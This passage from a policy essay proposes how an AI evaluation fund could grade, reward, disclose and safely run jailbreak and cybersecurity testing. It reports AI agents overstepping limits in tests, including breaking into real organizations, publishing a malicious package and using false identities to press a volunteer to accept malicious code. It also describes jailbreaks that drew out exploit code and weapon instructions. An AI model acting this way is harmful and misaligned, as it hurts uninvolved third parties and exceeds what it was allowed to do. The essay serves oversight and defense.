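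Governments could run bounties too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed that Congress extend a Defense Department bounty for AI security flaws to cover unsafe behavior. That would free researchers from developers' terms, but only for models the department uses.

### Who decides how bad a finding is

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write a program that exploited one. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

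Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities," but it added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low severity grade. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and develops competing models, so its interest is harder to guess. No neutral party in the dispute graded the jailbreak on an agreed scale.

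Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily attackers can obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Graders can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to argue a bad result away.

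This draft scale is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but the fund shouldn't use it unchanged to set rewards. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher kept it confidential. The fund would therefore pay less for difficult work kept confidential than for reports of jailbreaks already circulating online. Rewards should depend mainly on what the jailbreak lets attackers do and how widely it works.

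Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and presumably sees many of these disputes from the tester's side. They propose a public grading scale and an appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to include these cases in its published statistics.

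An evaluation fund could go further and appoint the graders itself. It should pay them the same fee for every report and choose people who don't work for the developer or the finder. Because alarming results help the fund argue for a bigger budget, it should also publish its grading scale before testing starts and let developers add a written reply to each grade.

### Flaws that affect several developers

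Confidentiality agreements make it harder to share jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may not be free to tell the others. Some companies have no useful channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programs are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long efforts across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

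Companies may also stay silent for legal reasons, since acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim's lawyer could later use to show negligence. If so, sending reports through the fund would help, because the fund would have its own record of when the company received them.

Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a reporting system to go with their safe harbor. Researchers would fill in a standard form with the model's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the people it could affect. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and a coordination center would send each report to every developer, distributor or other company it concerned.

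In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step because the tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

The fund could use the same channel and pay one bounty for each shared flaw. It might pay $20,000 for the flaw plus $5,000 for each additional developer whose model has it. A jailbreak that worked on five companies' models would earn $40,000, compared with $100,000 from five separate bounties. The extra payments would give the finder a reason to check other models. All five companies should hear about it on the same day, so that none can fix its model first and advertise it as safer.

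### Three ways to pay for a test

The fund could offer prizes for flaws, commission tests at a fixed price, or combine the two and re-check some of the results. With $10 million, and the same costs and chances as before, it would get roughly this:

| | Prizes only | Fixed commissions | Mix with re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | 20 prizes of $500,000 | 100 tests | 75 tests, 15 re-checks and $1 million of prizes |
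| Serious flaws found | 20 | 20 | About 17, plus any that win prizes |
| Null results | Mostly unpublished | Published | Published, with some re-checked |
| Who chooses the models | Testers | The fund | Mostly the fund |
| Main weakness | Testers chase weak models | Teams may not try hard | More work to run |

A commissioned team should pre-register its method by filing a plan with the fund before testing. The plan would set out the team's questions, the number of attempts and what will count as a failure. Otherwise, the team could change its definition of a dangerous answer after seeing the results, loosening it to make the report more dramatic or tightening it to please the developer. The fund should keep the plan secret until the test is over, so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

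Medicine offers good evidence that registering research plans in advance matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their plans, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

A strict plan would stop a team from following up unexpected results, and some of the most important findings are surprises. The fund could leave a fifth of a team's time free for unplanned work, as long as the report clearly separated those results from the planned ones.

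A team paid a fixed commission could still collect its fee and barely look. Re-checking a random fifth of the tests would discourage this, as it probably did in Gujarat, and would also help estimate how many flaws everyone is missing. Suppose two teams test the same 100 models and each finds 20 serious flaws, but only eight flaws are on both lists. The second team has caught 40% of what the first one found. If it is equally good at catching the others, its 20 flaws are 40% of the total, so there are about 50 flaws and both teams have missed about 18. If the teams look in the same places, they will overlap more and this estimate will be too low, so the fund should choose a second team with different methods.

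Prizes are a good way to fund better test methods, which are hard to commission because nobody can plan an invention. The think tank CNAS (2026) credits a new automated technique with making jailbreaks much easier to find. In April 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. One new method for finding jailbreaks can be worth more than a hundred individual jailbreaks. The fund could wait a year and reward the methods that other teams had found most useful, which would be easier than predicting their value.

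A mix of commissions, prizes and re-checks looks best to start with. It would find slightly fewer flaws for the money than commissions alone, but the re-checks would show whether null results are reliable. The fund could shrink the prize budget if prizes mostly attracted copies of known jailbreaks.

### When to publish

Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it helps criminals, but customers and governments are left with a false picture of the model if the jailbreak is never disclosed. Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological and nuclear risks requires participants to get the company's consent before disclosing a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

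Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. There is a precedent for such a delay. In 2023, researchers found that a simple request could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

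An evaluation fund has an extra problem, because it also publishes null results. If it released those immediately and held back reports of flaws, people would learn to read a delay as bad news. The fund should therefore publish a short statement on a fixed date after every test, say 30 days after it ends, giving the result and its severity but not the method. The general method could follow at 90 days. Someone at the fund, rather than the developer, would decide on any extension. The fund would tell developers and the government about serious flaws immediately.

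Even 30 days can be a long time for customers. MacCarthy points out that Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on July 9, 2026, and disclosed on August 5 that the model had broken into another company during a test. If the fund tested a model before release, it should publish its statement by launch day.

Instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret permanently. New attack methods are harder to judge because a technique that helps evaluators find jailbreaks in hours could help criminals do the same. The fund could give such a method to accredited teams first and publish it once developers have a defense.

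### When testing itself causes harm

Safety testing can now create risks of its own, because evaluators give AI agents tools and tell them to break into computers. In 2024 Klyman and colleagues wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks," which was reasonable when testing mostly meant typing questions into a chatbot.

Irregular was the outside firm whose mistake let Muse Spark onto the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* noted that Meta's disclosure was the third of its kind within weeks.

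Anthropic had used Irregular too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

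Even this careful review missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The same partner had built the test environments in all four cases.

The UK institute's accident was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, to see what the models could really do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer there to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without breaking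 the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.

The people at risk in these cases had not agreed to take part in a test and were not paying for it. The fund should therefore make containment a condition of every commission. An engineer from outside the team would check for open connections before the test, someone would monitor the agents while they worked, and the commission would pay for both. The UK institute now plans real-time monitoring and will require its staff to justify internet access. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

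Rewards could make the problem worse. A large prize for proof that a model attacks real companies would favor testers who left the internet connection open. The fund should pay the same for proof that a model breaks out of one simulated network into another, and nothing extra for harm to outsiders. It should also spread cybersecurity tests over several firms, since one firm's mistakes affected both Anthropic and Meta.

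*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI models in use. Evaluators need a similar system for harm caused by their tests. A team that promptly reports its own accident should keep its fee, and a team that hides one should lose its accreditation. If teams lost their income after every accident, a team that found a stranger's data in its test logs would have a strong reason to delete the logs. The fund should also hold a reserve to compensate victims.
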